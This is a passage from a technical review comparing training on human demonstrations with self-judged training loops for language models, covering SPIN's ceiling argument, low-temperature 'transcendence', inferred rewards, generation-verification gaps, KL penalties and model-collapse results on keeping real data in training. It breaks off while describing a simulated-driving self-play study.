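### A frozen earlier self

Shafayat and colleagues froze the judge by having the starting model vote on every DAPO problem once, storing the majority answers, and training against them. This made training much more stable, with results comparable to the best from changing votes. The stored answers differ from problem to problem, so a model that always answered 0 would be rewarded only where the stored answer was 0.

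But a frozen earlier copy of the model only partly prevents drift, because it adds no information that the starting model lacked. If the starting model's majority answer was wrong, the label stays wrong throughout training. CREAM's previous judge and the initial answers in Temporal Self-Rewarding have the same limitation. Those initial answers can give the model examples to move away from, but the current model still judges which answers are better.

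Wang, He and colleagues ran one round of CREAM with the consistency rate based on rankings from either the earlier model or an external reward model. For Llama-3, the choice made little difference, with averages of 81.7 and 81.6. For Llama-2, the average fell from 49.4 to 48.8 with the earlier model's rankings and rose to 50.2 with the external ones. An earlier model may be an adequate check when the starting model is already good, but the weaker model needed outside information to improve.

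Outside information can also help without supplying training labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used them only to decide when to stop. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same point as accuracy on the other tests, so stopping there kept most of the improvement and avoided the collapse.

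## Whether demonstrations cap improvement

Demonstrations bring outside information into every training pair, which self-judged loops lack. The supposed price is a ceiling on how good the model can become. The argument for it is short:

1. SPIN stops changing the model when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations.
2. The demonstrations are only as good as the people or models that wrote them.
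3. The model therefore cannot surpass those authors.

The groups that introduced the two methods both accept that demonstrations cap improvement. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM". Yuan and colleagues criticize SPIN because "once the model generations reach human performance, they are bottlenecked". They credit this point to Chen and colleagues, so both groups are making the same argument. Chen and colleagues derive it from their Theorem 5.2, not from an experiment.

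Yuan and colleagues also argue that the size and quality of human preference data limit a model trained with RLHF. They believe a judge that keeps learning can raise that limit.

### When training stops short of the demonstrations

Training may not reach the fixed point in Theorem 5.2 when the data and network are limited. A model may lack the capacity or knowledge to write like a much larger one, so it could stop improving well below the level of the demonstrations. SPIN's shrinking gains and its parity with SFT on newer models are compatible with such a limit, but neither establishes it.

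A model that starts above its demonstrators can also remain above them if training stops early. In the three-answer example, one round of SPIN lowered the better starting model from 0.73 to 0.69, which was still above the demonstrations' 0.67. Stopping early does not, however, enable SPIN to raise a weaker model above its demonstrators.

The theorem also covers only the kinds of prompt in the demonstration set. A model that learns from chat answers to write out its steps might do better at school mathematics, regardless of how good the demonstrators are at it. Such side effects could raise the model's test score above the demonstrators' score, although the training objective does not target them.

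### Demonstrations that are better than their authors

Whether demonstrations are only as good as the people who write them depends on how a developer collects them. People can look things up, revise a draft and discard a bad one. A developer can also choose among several people's answers, as Yuan and colleagues did when they kept only the highest-ranked answers from Open Assistant. Suppose three volunteers each have a 50% chance of writing a good answer. If a reliable reader keeps the best of the three, 87.5% of the demonstrations will be good. A model that matched these demonstrations exactly would be better than any of the volunteers.

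Without such selection, exact imitation falls short even of the best demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ demonstrators who answer each kind of prompt equally often. If $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$, a perfect imitator gives it with probability

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x).$$

The imitator's expected quality is then the average of the demonstrators' expected qualities, so it cannot exceed that of the best demonstrator. If one demonstrator is right 60% of the time and another 80%, the imitator is right 70% of the time.

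The assumption that everyone answers every kind of prompt matters. Suppose a doctor and a mechanic are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. If each answers only questions in their own field, a model that imitates both exactly is right 90% of the time in both fields, while either person alone would average 70%. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might surpass its demonstrators like this if they dropped their assumption, but they leave the analysis to later work.

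### Averaging out individual errors

Even when everyone answers everything, a model can surpass its demonstrators if it gives their most common answer instead of copying the whole mixture. Developers can approximate this by lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$, a setting that changes how a trained model draws each token:

$$p_\tau(y)\;\propto\;p(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 69% and 31%. Near zero, the model almost always takes the more likely option. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit as the temperature approaches zero. They show that some low temperature beats the best demonstrator if and only if always taking the most likely answer does.

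For example, suppose three demonstrators answer five-option questions drawn equally from three subjects. Each demonstrator knows a different subject perfectly and guesses on the other two, so each answers about 47% of the questions correctly. A model that imitates all three also gets about 47% right. But on every question, the model gives the right option a probability of 47% and each wrong option 13%, so at a temperature near zero it answers every question correctly.

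Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from Lichess, a free chess site. They did not give the models a board or a statement of the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, a second from players rated up to 1,300, and a third from players rated up to 1,500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine.

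At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 reached roughly 1,450 to 1,500. They surpassed every player in their training data, but only at low temperatures. The advantage came mainly from a few positions. In 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player often chooses sensible moves and then loses through one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move remains the most common.

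The model trained on chess players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a better player who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1,500 share more of their weaknesses. The stronger group's moves varied less, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occurred many times, mostly openings and endgames, and they compared only three groups.

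Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the claim that lower temperatures remove errors, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed their demonstrators, because the experiment had no identifiable ones to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

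A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), lists skill denoising (the removal of errors), skill selection and skill generalisation as ways a model can surpass the sources of its training data. The researchers used simulated experts to write training data from a structured collection of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass those experts.

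A model trained with SPIN could match the demonstrations during training and still beat the demonstrators when sampled at a low temperature. In the three-answer example, it would always give answer B, which has a quality of 0.7, while the demonstrators average 0.67. It would never give C, the best answer, because the demonstrators gave it only a tenth of the time. A low temperature also doesn't remove errors that most demonstrators share. If most people wrongly believe that Southampton's commuters take the bus, the model repeats that belief more consistently at a lower temperature.

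UltraChat is a poor source for this kind of averaging because ChatGPT wrote all of its answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low temperature can also improve on a single demonstrator whose only errors are random. SPIN's model might therefore avoid ChatGPT's random errors but not its consistent ones.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The ceiling argument assumes that training aims at the demonstrations themselves. A developer can instead treat them as evidence of what makes an answer good, infer a reward from them, and train the model to earn as much of that reward as possible. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, do this by comparing a model before and after SFT. Their reward is

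$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ the same model after SFT. An answer earns a high reward if learning from the demonstrations made it more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the SFT model further with this reward and a KL penalty. The reward formula applies to any answer to any prompt, so unlike SPIN this method can train on prompts that have no demonstration.

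If the penalty has strength $\lambda$ and measures distance from the SFT model, the exact optimum is

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

This optimum generally differs from the demonstrations, because the method amplifies the changes that SFT made. In the three-answer example, suppose the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and SFT brings it exactly to the demonstrations' 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, one of the values used in the experiments, the optimum gives B a probability of about 0.985. Mean quality rises to 0.70, above the demonstrators' 0.67. But the probability of C falls below 0.01, because SFT had already made C less likely. Similarly, if SFT taught the model a bad habit, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, PPO would strengthen it.

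In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B on Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 demonstrations. They then ran PPO on prompts from another collection, UltraFeedback, without using its answers.

| Training | IFEval | GSM8K | GPQA | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, plain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, two epochs | 42.45 | 46.47 | 23.88 | 8.95 | 4.60 | 29.96 |
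| SFT, six epochs | 39.21 | 29.04 | 16.74 | 9.75 | 4.97 | 24.22 |
| SPIN | 45.08 | 42.99 | 19.87 | 5.81 | 4.29 | 28.29 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 47.60 | 46.93 | 24.33 | 12.47 | 13.23 | 32.43 |

The average gives the four tests equal weight and includes a stricter IFEval score and a second GPQA score. Zhang and colleagues write that SPIN improved on SFT, but their average for SPIN is 1.67 points lower than for SFT. Self-Rewarding PPO scored higher than both, which suggests that a reward inferred from demonstrations remains useful on new prompts.

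Some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. The plain AlpacaEval win rate almost tripled, while the length-adjusted rate rose by about 40%. In another experiment, the researchers expanded the SFT data with 9,000 answers that GPT-4 had written to UltraFeedback prompts. PPO then raised the plain win rates of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B by 5 and 9 points, but their length-adjusted rates fell slightly. However, PPO improved both models' mathematics, and Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score rose from 47.31 to 53.22.

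The gains were also uneven across tests. Without the GPT-4 answers, PPO raised Llama-3-8B from 28.42 to 41.49 on IFEval but lowered it from 25.67 to 18.30 on GPQA with written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward generalises less well when the pretrained model is weak or the demonstrations are poor. They compare their model with models trained in other ways, not with the people and models that wrote the demonstrations, so the experiments don't establish whether it surpassed those demonstrators.

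Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) infer a reward through a game in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, trains one model in two roles. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic is given that answer alongside an expert's and has to identify the expert's or declare a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy receives 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. A tie gives each role a preset reward between 0 and 1. The critic also trains on stored answers from earlier in training so that it can still recognise old mistakes.

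RARO is useful when demonstrations contain answers but not the reasoning behind them. SFT on bare answers does not train the model to reason. In principle, training could instead maximise the total probability of reaching the expert's answer across all lines of reasoning, but there are far too many to sum over. RARO's critic judges only the final answer, so the policy can develop whatever reasoning helps it produce a convincing one.

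Cai and colleagues compared RARO with several other methods that learn without an answer checker. One was three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer always preferred, which is essentially SPIN. RARO's accuracy was 13.7% higher than the baselines' on a version of Countdown and 8.2% higher on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. Its win rate against expert poems, judged by GPT-5, was 19.1% higher. On Countdown, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with an answer checker.

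These leads are over other training methods, so the poetry result doesn't show that the model writes better poems than the poets. The training objective doesn't reward surpassing the experts either. The critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, so if the policy wrote noticeably better answers, the critic could learn to reject them for that reason. This hardly matters in mathematics, where no answer can be more correct than a correct expert answer. RARO also needs an expert answer for every training question, so unlike Self-Rewarding PPO, it cannot use unanswered prompts.

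### How much a model can gain from its own grades

Self-judged loops have no fixed set of answers to match, but they have a limit of their own. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much better a model's answers become when a judge filters them. Let $J(p)$ be the expected quality of model $p$'s answers by an outside measure, such as the share that are correct. A judge $v$ scores each answer, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones. The reweighted model is

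$$p_v(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)\,w\big(v(x,y)\big),$$

and the generation-verification gap is the improvement that this reweighting brings:

$$\mathrm{gap}(p,v)=J(p_v)-J(p).$$

In self-improvement, the same model produces and judges the answers. The table shows the gap for a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time, depending on which of its answers it accepts.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Gap |
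|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 80% | +20 points |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 48% | −12 points |

In the first row, the model accepts 48 correct and 12 wrong answers out of every 100 it writes. In the last row, it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, so training on the accepted answers would make it worse.

To improve itself, a model only has to favour correct answers over wrong ones when judging the answers it actually writes. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Only 60% of its verdicts are right, yet 93% of the answers it accepts are correct, 3 points more than among all its answers. The common summary that a model can improve itself only where it judges better than it writes is therefore a useful guide but not quite accurate.

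A positive gap leads to a better model only if training reproduces the filtered answers. Song and colleagues show that the gain in quality is at least the gap minus the quality lost in training. The measured gain exceeded the gap for some of their models because training also taught them to put the final answer in the required format, even where the answer itself had not changed.

### Where models can and cannot judge themselves

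Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models without instruction tuning. Each model wrote 128 answers to every prompt and judged each answer once. The table gives results for four sizes of Qwen-2 on school mathematics, factual questions and small Sudoku puzzles. The models judged factual answers by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", and judged the other answers through written reasoning.

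| Task | Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Accuracy (%) | 26.19 | 48.82 | 76.42 | 81.69 |
| GSM8K | Gap (points) | 0.21 | 1.26 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy (%) | 6.51 | 13.87 | 29.09 | 41.45 |
| Natural Questions | Gap (points) | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Sudoku | Accuracy (%) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 2.09 | 8.82 |
| Sudoku | Gap (points) | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 16.99 |

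On Natural Questions, the largest model answered 41% of the questions correctly but could hardly tell those answers from its wrong ones. Checking a fact from memory requires the same knowledge as stating it. A model that hasn't learned how Southampton's commuters travel has little basis for rejecting an invented percentage. A well-researched demonstration could supply the missing fact.

Sudoku is the opposite case, because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that even checking a grid takes more reasoning than the smaller models had, and that the models had seen examples of checking mathematics during pretraining but not of checking Sudoku.

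On GSM8K the gaps were small but mostly positive. Song and colleagues say that very small models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, cannot improve themselves. Yet they measured a positive gap for that model under seven of eight judging methods, though most were below one point. These small gaps are consistent with the weak gains that Yuan and colleagues saw in mathematics.

To compare models of different accuracy, Song and colleagues also divided the gap on each question by the largest improvement still possible. With some judging methods, this relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. The pattern was much less consistent in instruction-trained models, the kind most developers would use.

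When models judged one another, a stronger judge produced a larger gap for the same writer. With the same judge, a stronger writer produced a smaller gap because its mistakes were harder to detect. A model trained on its own judgments therefore has to become a better judge to keep improving at the same rate.

Song and colleagues also tested repeated rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the current model as the judge in each round. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer. Yuan and colleagues' model kept improving over its two self-judged rounds, which is compatible with this limit.

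Song and colleagues then counted how often at least one of several sampled answers was correct. Over the rounds, this share rose for small samples but fell for large ones, which means the model had lost some rare correct answers it could previously produce. Replacing the model's verdicts with the true answers prevented the loss, but using a larger model as the judge did not. The cause was therefore mistaken verdicts, not training on self-generated text as such. A better outside judge can raise the limit, but while it still makes mistakes, training can lead the model to repeat the wrong answers it accepts.

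These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may be better at recognising their own errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) re-examines the same gap for factual questions.

### Which limit comes first

Training a model to match human demonstrations stops helping when its answers are as good as the demonstrations, while training it on its own judgments stops helping when it can no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. Which limit comes first depends on the model and the task.

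| Situation | Imitating demonstrations | Training on the model's own grades |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks knowledge that the demonstrations contain | Can improve the model | Brings little or no gain |
| The model writes worse answers than the demonstrators but recognises good ones | Helps until the model matches the demonstrators | Helps until the gap closes |
| The model writes better answers than the demonstrators and recognises its mistakes | Lowers quality if training runs to completion | Can still improve the model |
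| The model writes better answers than the demonstrators but cannot recognise its mistakes | Lowers quality if training runs to completion | Brings no reliable gain |

Exact SPIN training does end at a ceiling set by the demonstrations, but that ceiling applies to the average quality of the model's answers on prompts like those in the training set. Sampling at a low temperature can make the model's answers better than the demonstrators' if the demonstrators make different errors, and using an inferred reward may do so if SFT moved the model in a good direction. Neither method helps much with a mistake that nearly all the demonstrators make.

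Demonstrations that help one model can hold back a stronger one. A strong current model would probably write better answers than those in UltraChat, so imitating them would limit its open-ended writing more than training on its own judgments would. Answers that specialists had researched and checked might still teach it facts it could not learn by grading its own answers.

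## How much outside data is enough

A model can train on its own grades while a penalty, or a regular supply of demonstrations, keeps its answers close to the demonstrators' without requiring exact copies. Stronger constraints leave less room for both improvement and drift.

### One penalty limits both gains and losses

Suppose the model gives each answer a grade $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, and training maximises the average grade minus a penalty for moving away from the demonstrations:

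$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

This is the objective behind RLHF and DPO, with the model's own grades as the reward and the demonstrations in place of the reference model. Making the same substitutions in its solution gives the best model:

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

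Each answer's probability is its share of the demonstrations multiplied by a factor that grows with its grade. An answer that the demonstrators would never give has a share of zero, so its probability is zero whatever its grade.

In the earlier three-answer example, the demonstrations contain A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, with a mean quality of 0.67. Suppose the judge scores its favourite answer 1 and the others 0. At $\beta=1$, training multiplies the favourite's probability by $e$ (about 2.72), then rescales all three probabilities to sum to 1. If the judge wrongly favours A, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.52 and 0.07, and mean quality falls to 0.60. If it rightly favours C, mean quality rises to 0.72.

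| $\beta$ | Quality if the judge favours A | KL from demonstrations | Quality if the judge favours C | KL from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.006 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

At $\beta=0.25$, training with a good judge raises the model's quality far above the demonstrators' average, which exact SPIN training cannot do. Using demonstrations as a penalty therefore doesn't impose the same ceiling as using them as the target. But at the same setting, a bad judge lowers the model's quality almost to 0.4, the quality of the worst answer. The penalty depends only on how far the model has moved, so it restrains good and bad changes alike.

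The same is true for any set of answers. If $u(y)$ is the quality of an answer, the change in mean quality is

$$\sum_y\big(p(y\mid x)-p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\big)\,u(y).$$

When quality lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if every answer that gained probability has quality 1 and every answer that lost probability has quality 0. The change therefore cannot exceed the total probability that moved, which is the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Writing $Q$ for mean quality,

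$$\big|Q(p)-Q(p_{\text{data}})\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})}.$$

For the mistaken judge at $\beta=1$, the limit is 0.23 and the actual loss is 0.07. The inequality doesn't involve the judge, so it holds even if the judge changes from round to round.

A developer can also set the limit in advance by choosing $\beta$. Because $p^*$ does at least as well on the objective as the demonstrations themselves, its KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in grade. Pinsker's inequality limits that gain too, so $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and hence $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}\le 1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=5$, mean quality stays within 0.1 of that of the demonstrations, however good or bad the judge is.

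This protection requires measuring the penalty from the demonstrations in every round. The usual loop measures it from the latest model, so each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the judge stays the same, four rounds at $\beta=1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta=0.25$.

The limit is also weak for long answers. Once the KL divergence reaches 2, the inequality allows any change between 0 and 1, and a 100-token answer reaches 2 with an average divergence of 0.02 per token. A developer with one demonstration per prompt doesn't know $p_{\text{data}}$ and would normally substitute an SFT model. The penalty then keeps the model close to the SFT model's mistakes as well as to the demonstrations.

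### Keeping real data in the training set

Training on real data in every round is another way to anchor a loop. Much of the theory comes from research on model collapse, the gradual degradation of models that train repeatedly on their own output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

In the simplest case, one fits a bell curve to some data, draws samples from the curve, fits a new curve to the samples, and repeats. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the curve's expected spread shrinks towards zero. Larger samples slow the process but don't stop it. They then ask how much real data would prevent such a collapse. Each round trains on the full set of real examples plus $\rho$ generated examples for every real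 one. Their main theorem guarantees that the model returns to the best available fit if

$$\rho\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12.$$

The distance between the real data and the closest fit the model can achieve is $\varepsilon$. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at that fit, and $L$ measures how much the likelihood's curvature varies between examples. If the model can fit the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition is $\rho<1/2$, so generated examples may make up to a third of the training set.

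The theorem assumes unlimited samples and a starting model already close to the best fit. A second theorem shows that, with finite samples, the model stays within a neighbourhood of that fit. Bertrand and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. For instance, when the model can represent any distribution, an exact round blends the real data with the current model. The remaining mismatch shrinks by a factor of $\rho/(1+\rho)$, so any fixed share of real data is eventually enough.

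*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) later relaxed the condition to $\rho<\alpha/(2L\varepsilon)$, provided $L\varepsilon<\alpha$. If $L\varepsilon/\alpha$ is 0.1, the original theorem allows 31% of the training set to be generated and the newer one allows 83%. The thresholds therefore depend more on what researchers can prove than on where training breaks down.

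Bertrand and colleagues tested image models, and those trained only on their own output deteriorated in every case. One diffusion model remained stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when trained on equal amounts of real and generated images. The same kind of model was stable on a set of faces only when $\rho$ was below one half. The real images were the same in every round, so stability did not require new real images.

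Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacing old data with keeping it. They analyse linear regression, where each new model fits labels that earlier models generated, with added noise. If each batch replaces the last, the test error after $n$ fits is $n$ times the error of the first. If the batches accumulate, it is

$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$$

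times that error, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After ten fits, the error has grown tenfold with replacement and by 55% with accumulation, even though only a tenth of the accumulated data is real. The later batches do less harm because each is a smaller part of the whole. The original data still matters, since a growing set of purely generated data lets the error rise without limit, though slowly.

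Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Replacing the stories each round raised the test loss, while accumulating them kept it level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the "real" data came from stronger models, as in SPIN's main experiment. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation still produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

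### When a judge chooses the generated data

The results of Bertrand and Gerstgrasser concern random errors, because nothing in their loops selects among the generated examples. Selection consistently pushes the model towards what the judge prefers. Ferbach and colleagues model this by having someone choose one of $K$ outputs, with better-liked outputs more likely to be chosen, and training the next model on the chosen outputs. When $K$ is large, $t$ such rounds are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta=1/t$. Training only on the chosen outputs therefore eventually leaves only the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could produce.

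Mixing in reference data changes the result. If every round uses $\rho$ selected outputs for each reference example, the model no longer settles on the reference distribution, because selection keeps pulling it towards higher scores. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score, on an exponential scale, ends up above its starting value. They also prove that when $\rho<1/(K-1)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le-\log\big(1-\rho(K-1)\big).$$

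With four outputs to choose from, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, this guarantee requires at least three quarters of the training data to come from the reference set.

A simpler limit applies to any share and any judge. If a fraction $g$ of the training data is generated and the model reproduces the mixture exactly, at least $1-g$ of its distribution comes from the reference data. Its mean quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, then can't differ from that of the reference data by more than $g$. In the three-answer example with half demonstrations, mean quality must stay between 0.54 and 0.84.

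The next table applies this kind of selection to the three answers. The model starts out matching the demonstrations, the judge again scores its preferred answer 1 and the others 0, and there are many outputs to choose from. The figures are exact calculations from these assumptions, not experimental results.

| Training data in each round | Favours A, 3 rounds | Favours A, 10 rounds | Favours C, 3 rounds | Favours C, 10 rounds |
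|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest selected answers only | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Demonstrations and all selected answers so far, in equal batches | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Half demonstrations, half latest selected answers | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Accumulating data slows drift here but doesn't stop it, because demonstrations make up a smaller share of the total with each batch. Keeping that share constant stops the drift, but it also prevents most of the improvement that a good judge would bring.

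Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10 when they selected the images that a classifier was most confident about. Training only on selected images made some categories increasingly common and others rarer. With two real images for every selected one, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

A small share of real data may not be enough if the model outputs used for training are badly selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image model when an attacker influenced which outputs it trained on. A consistent bias in a self-judging model's grades could have a similar effect, even without an attacker.

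The judge in a self-judged loop can also change as the model does. The closest theory is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), which analyses a loop where people's preferences shift in response to the model. Reference data stabilises this loop too, and the paper gives a method for choosing its share and content. The experiments used small images and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a current model grading its own answers.

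### Seven demonstrations from one writer

These theories describe shares of data and strengths of penalties, but a developer also needs to know how many demonstrations to collect. A few can be enough for a narrow goal, as Shaikh and colleagues showed with DITTO, a method they designed for one person's writing. Their main test used 20 authors, with seven writing samples each for training. GPT-4 compared the methods' outputs and chose the one that sounded more like the author. The table gives the average share of comparisons each method won.

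| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

SPIN, SFT and DITTO started from the same version of Mistral 7B and used the same samples. SPIN did worse than SFT on both kinds of writing, so with this few demonstrations, results depend heavily on how a method uses them.

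An ablation by Shaikh and colleagues suggests why. When they updated DITTO's normally fixed reference model during training, as SPIN does, DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. They suspect overfitting. The result also fits the calculation above, in which measuring the penalty from the latest model lets the total change keep growing. Removing comparisons with answers from earlier versions lowered the win rate less, to 63.6%.

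Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. Three demonstrations improved the win rate by about 12% over a single one, and seven improved it by about 15%. Performance declined after about six rounds of training on the same demonstrations.

DITTO needed only seven samples to teach a model how someone writes, but the test did not measure whether the model gained knowledge or kept its other abilities. The main comparisons scored outputs on how closely they resembled the author's writing, which is also what DITTO trains for. In a smaller study, sixteen people each gave four demonstrations and then chose which emails they preferred, without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning won 55.5% of its own.

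### A small human set in a self-judged loop

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero, a training loop that generates its own questions and labels without human examples. Both methods train two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger writes questions and gets the highest reward when the solver answers about half of them correctly. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label.

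R-Few gives the challenger up to five randomly chosen human examples before it writes a question, and sometimes none so that it can still explore. It also trains the solver on human questions alongside the generated ones. Yu and colleagues used 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, and compared the results with General-Reasoner, a model that other researchers had trained on the whole collection. The scores are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

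| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few used 5% of the examples and had a better average than General-Reasoner, which trained on all of them. With the smaller model, R-Few was 3.6 points behind. How much outside data is enough therefore seems to depend on the model, with the stronger one able to do more with a few examples. However, General-Reasoner also used a different training method, so the number of examples may not fully explain these results.

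Yu and colleagues also tracked the generated questions, which gives more direct evidence about drift. Under R-Zero, a measure of question variety based on distinct word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text naturally contains more distinct pairs. Under R-Few, variety and length stayed stable. The questions became harder under both methods, but Yu and colleagues attribute R-Zero's increase mainly to length.

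It is unclear how much of this stability came from the human data. R-Few also gives the challenger a brief round of SFT to teach it the required format, and it trains the solver only on questions of medium difficulty. Removing either feature from the 5% version on Qwen3-8B lowered its mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1. R-Zero averaged 67.6, so these two features could account for a large part of the difference between R-Few and R-Zero. The ablations did not include a version with both features but no human examples, which would have separated the effects.

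The comparison between 1% and 5% avoids this problem because only the amount of data changes. The additional examples raised the average by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. More than half of the smaller model's gain, and over 40% of the larger one's, came from one test, the GPQA-Diamond science questions. This is some evidence that more human data helps beyond 1%, but two amounts are too few to show where the benefit would stop.

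### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human data much more widely in a study of simulated driving, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained a driving program by having copies of it share the road, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Such a program can become competent without learning human customs, so it may drive too aggressively for the people around it.

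The researchers first trained a separate model to imitate between ten minutes and 30 hours of human driving, then froze it. During self-play, a KL penalty discouraged the driving program from deviating from the frozen model's choice of actions. They then tested the program in 10,000 new scenarios in which the other vehicles followed recorded human journeys, and in scenarios where copies of the program controlled every vehicle.

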